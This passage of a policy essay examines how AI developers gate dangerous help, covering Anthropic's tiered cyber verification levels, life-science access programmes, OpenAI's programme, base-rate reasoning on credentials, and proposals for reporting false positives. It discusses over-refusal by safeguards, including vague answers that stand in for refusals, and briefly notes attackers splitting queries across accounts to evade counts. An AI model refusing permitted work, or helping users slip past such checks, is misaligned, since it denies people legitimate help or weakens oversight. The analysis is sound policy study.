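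A developer could count each user's questions about dangerous subjects such as pathogens, but a microbiology student would also ask many of them. Attackers could keep their totals low by dividing their questions between accounts or between AI companies.

A single answer can be hard to judge too. Instructions for purifying a protein look routine if the grader doesn't know that the protein is a toxin, and the biology agents mostly missed such hazards. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which describes that test, concludes that current biosecurity safeguards are insufficient. Judging the answer avoids errors caused by the form of a request, but safeguards can still fail to recognise a hazard.

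### Access for verified security professionals

Trusted access programmes change the safeguards for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. In July 2026, Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity had a single level, which let approved professionals do dual-use work that Anthropic blocked by default on its Opus and Sonnet models. In October, the company replaced it with three levels, and it extended the programme to the more capable Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, sets out the terms:

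| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
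| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes their security work, and organisations also attest that they protect their accounts, for example with multi-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password). Protecting accounts helps prevent attackers from stealing access and using somebody else's good reputation.

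Red Team Access requires much stronger evidence. Applicants must have background checks and run the model on devices they control. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. The US export exception also depends on this kind of consent. Applicants for Red Team Access have to support their claim of consent with more than a sentence in a prompt.

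Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

Some activities remain off limits at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything requested with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns approved users that the model and its classifiers may still stop some permitted work. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm needs separate permission to use the models for clients. Most users must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

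### Access for life scientists

None of these cyber levels loosens the biology safeguards. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for those, developed with the US government, which gives approved professionals models with safeguards designed for research and development. The safeguards in other fields stay in place. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through the programme, and the company currently provides Mythos to a set of vetted organisations.

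In August, being a verified scientist did not exempt a user from Fable's block on professional biology. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* offered research groups 10,000 free or discounted places, and the head of each group had to prove their position at an academic or nonprofit institution. Because of the block, biologists and chemists who joined were still limited to Opus models. The company had checked their identity for a discount and had not assessed whether it could trust them with dangerous capabilities.

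OpenAI's programme is for institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks content connected with weapons or other acute risks and monitors for abuse. OpenAI accepts that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

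OpenAI's programme combines the two approaches. Safe completions limit the detail ordinary users get, and verification raises that limit for laboratories that have shown they can handle the information.

### Who is left out

A student on Claude's free plan can't join the cyber programme. One with a paid plan can apply for Defense Access, but not for permission to develop exploits, which some security courses teach. Their university could apply for Red Team Access, but Anthropic lists in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams as the applicants for that level, and a class of students fits none of these very well.

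Independent researchers face the same limit. Defense Access should cover much of what bug bounty hunters do, such as confirming and reporting flaws, but someone who builds exploits to show software makers how serious a flaw is would have to join an organisation.

Small firms can qualify for Red Team Access without a major accreditation. They need a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A new firm or a consultant working alone can't meet these conditions, even if they are skilled and honest.

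OpenAI's requirement for a service agreement is harder for small laboratories to meet, because researchers have to request an application through an account representative, which assumes their institution is already a suitable customer.

Access also depends on an organisation's location. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though the company was working with the government to include others. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed several reasons an organisation might not get access, including the laws where it operates and the risk that someone could force it to share its access. The page also said Anthropic would be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

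These concerns are reasonable, because a trustworthy laboratory may be unable to resist an untrustworthy government. But an applicant can do little about them. A researcher in a small public health institute abroad may have better reasons to study a local disease than anyone in the US and still be unable to provide the proof the programme requires.

### How far credentials predict intent

Whether a check reduces danger depends on how much more often honest people pass it than malicious people do. Suppose that 10,000 people want help with a risky kind of research and 100 of them intend harm. If the check passes 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones, 8,910 honest people and 5 malicious people get help. The malicious share falls from 1% to about 0.06%.

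That can justify a different decision. Under the earlier example's assumptions, the developer should block requests with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. It would therefore block this research for the public but allow it for verified users. The 990 honest applicants who fail the check would stay blocked.

Now suppose the malicious applicants are scientists in a state weapons programme, with genuine degrees and institute jobs. If 90% of them also pass, the malicious share among approved users is still 1%, so the check hasn't reduced it. This scenario is plausible. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and the users Anthropic banned in the chikungunya case and similar ones were also working scientists.

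Credentials are therefore better at excluding amateurs and anonymous criminals than government-backed professionals. That is still useful because a model's help probably makes more difference to an amateur. Verified users also risk losing their reputation and their account, and retained data lets the developer review their work over time, though less closely than an institutional review committee that can visit the laboratory.

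### The school and the firing circuit

The school's attendance rule and the fireworks question show what each method needs and where it can fail.

| What the safeguard judges | What it needs to know | Attendance rule | Firing circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the request | Which words, topics, tasks or patterns usually accompany harm | Should answer, but could react to a harmless feature | Answers or refuses depending on the wording |
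| Content of the answer | How much the answer would help someone do harm | Should write the full rule | Gives general guidance without component values |
| Identity of the user | Who is asking, for what purpose, and whether this is true | Has no reason to ask | Could give a licensed professional the full answer |

Judging the answer is the best method for the attendance rule. A list of valid absences and the name of an attendance officer don't help anyone cause harm, even if harmful rules have the same structure, so the safeguard doesn't need to know anything about the school. Verification would be a poor solution, since nobody should have to prove their identity to get help with a policy on funerals and sports fixtures. If a form-based safeguard blocked the school by mistake, the school would have no suitable verification programme to apply to and would have to rephrase the request or write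 the rule itself.

The firing circuit is a harder case. A safeguard that judges the form of the request wrongly refuses honest people who happen to phrase the question badly, while anyone who phrases it well gets the full instructions. Judging the answer spreads the burden more evenly because everyone gets the same general guidance. The professional loses some time, and the person with bad intentions has to find the details elsewhere.

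Judging the user could serve the professional better if a programme covered fireworks. The cyber and life science programmes don't, and a developer is unlikely to build one for every trade that uses dangerous materials. Even with a programme, an amateur with a harmless project would probably fail the check, and a licensed professional who misused the answer could harm the public.

For everyday requests, developers should judge the answer as far as they can. Verifying the user makes more sense for the few tasks where a useful answer has to contain dangerous details, such as building an exploit or altering a virus. Vague guidance wouldn't help the professionals who do this work, and giving everyone a full answer would be reckless.

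### Reporting false positives beside missed harms

Outsiders need comparable figures for both missed harmful requests and false positives to tell whether any of these methods works. A developer could catch every harmful request by blocking all biology questions, or avoid all false positives by blocking nothing, and look excellent in either case by publishing only the favorable figure.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that companies test their safeguards on shared benchmarks. The companies would publish results for each category of biological risk, false positive rates on benign prompts, how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when someone does.

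The breakdown by category would show a bad result in, say, toxicology that a good average could hide. The benign prompts also need to be borderline cases, like those in the research benchmarks, or almost any classifier will have a false positive rate near zero.

Another recommendation is to report on each major version of a product, not just once per model. This matters more now that developers sell the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so a single false positive rate would be wrong for both. Anthropic's three cyber levels also need separate figures, including how often the classifiers still block approved users.

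The report recommends trusted access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight to compensate for looser restrictions on the model. It also recommends that safeguards become stricter as models provide more biological uplift, and that companies explain how they reassess those safeguards when new evidence appears. Public reporting would be especially useful for restricted models. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that limiting access to biological AI models may make their capabilities less visible to outsiders and so complicate discussions about governing them.

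Safe completions create another problem for any such standard. A test that counts only refusals and blocks will score a vague answer to a harmless question as a success. OpenAI's four-point scale doesn't fully solve this, because a partial answer and a good alternative both score 3, and an average doesn't show how many users got each. A standard should therefore also report the share of harmless requests that receive a complete answer. Otherwise, developers could lower their false positive rates by replacing refusals with answers too vague to use.
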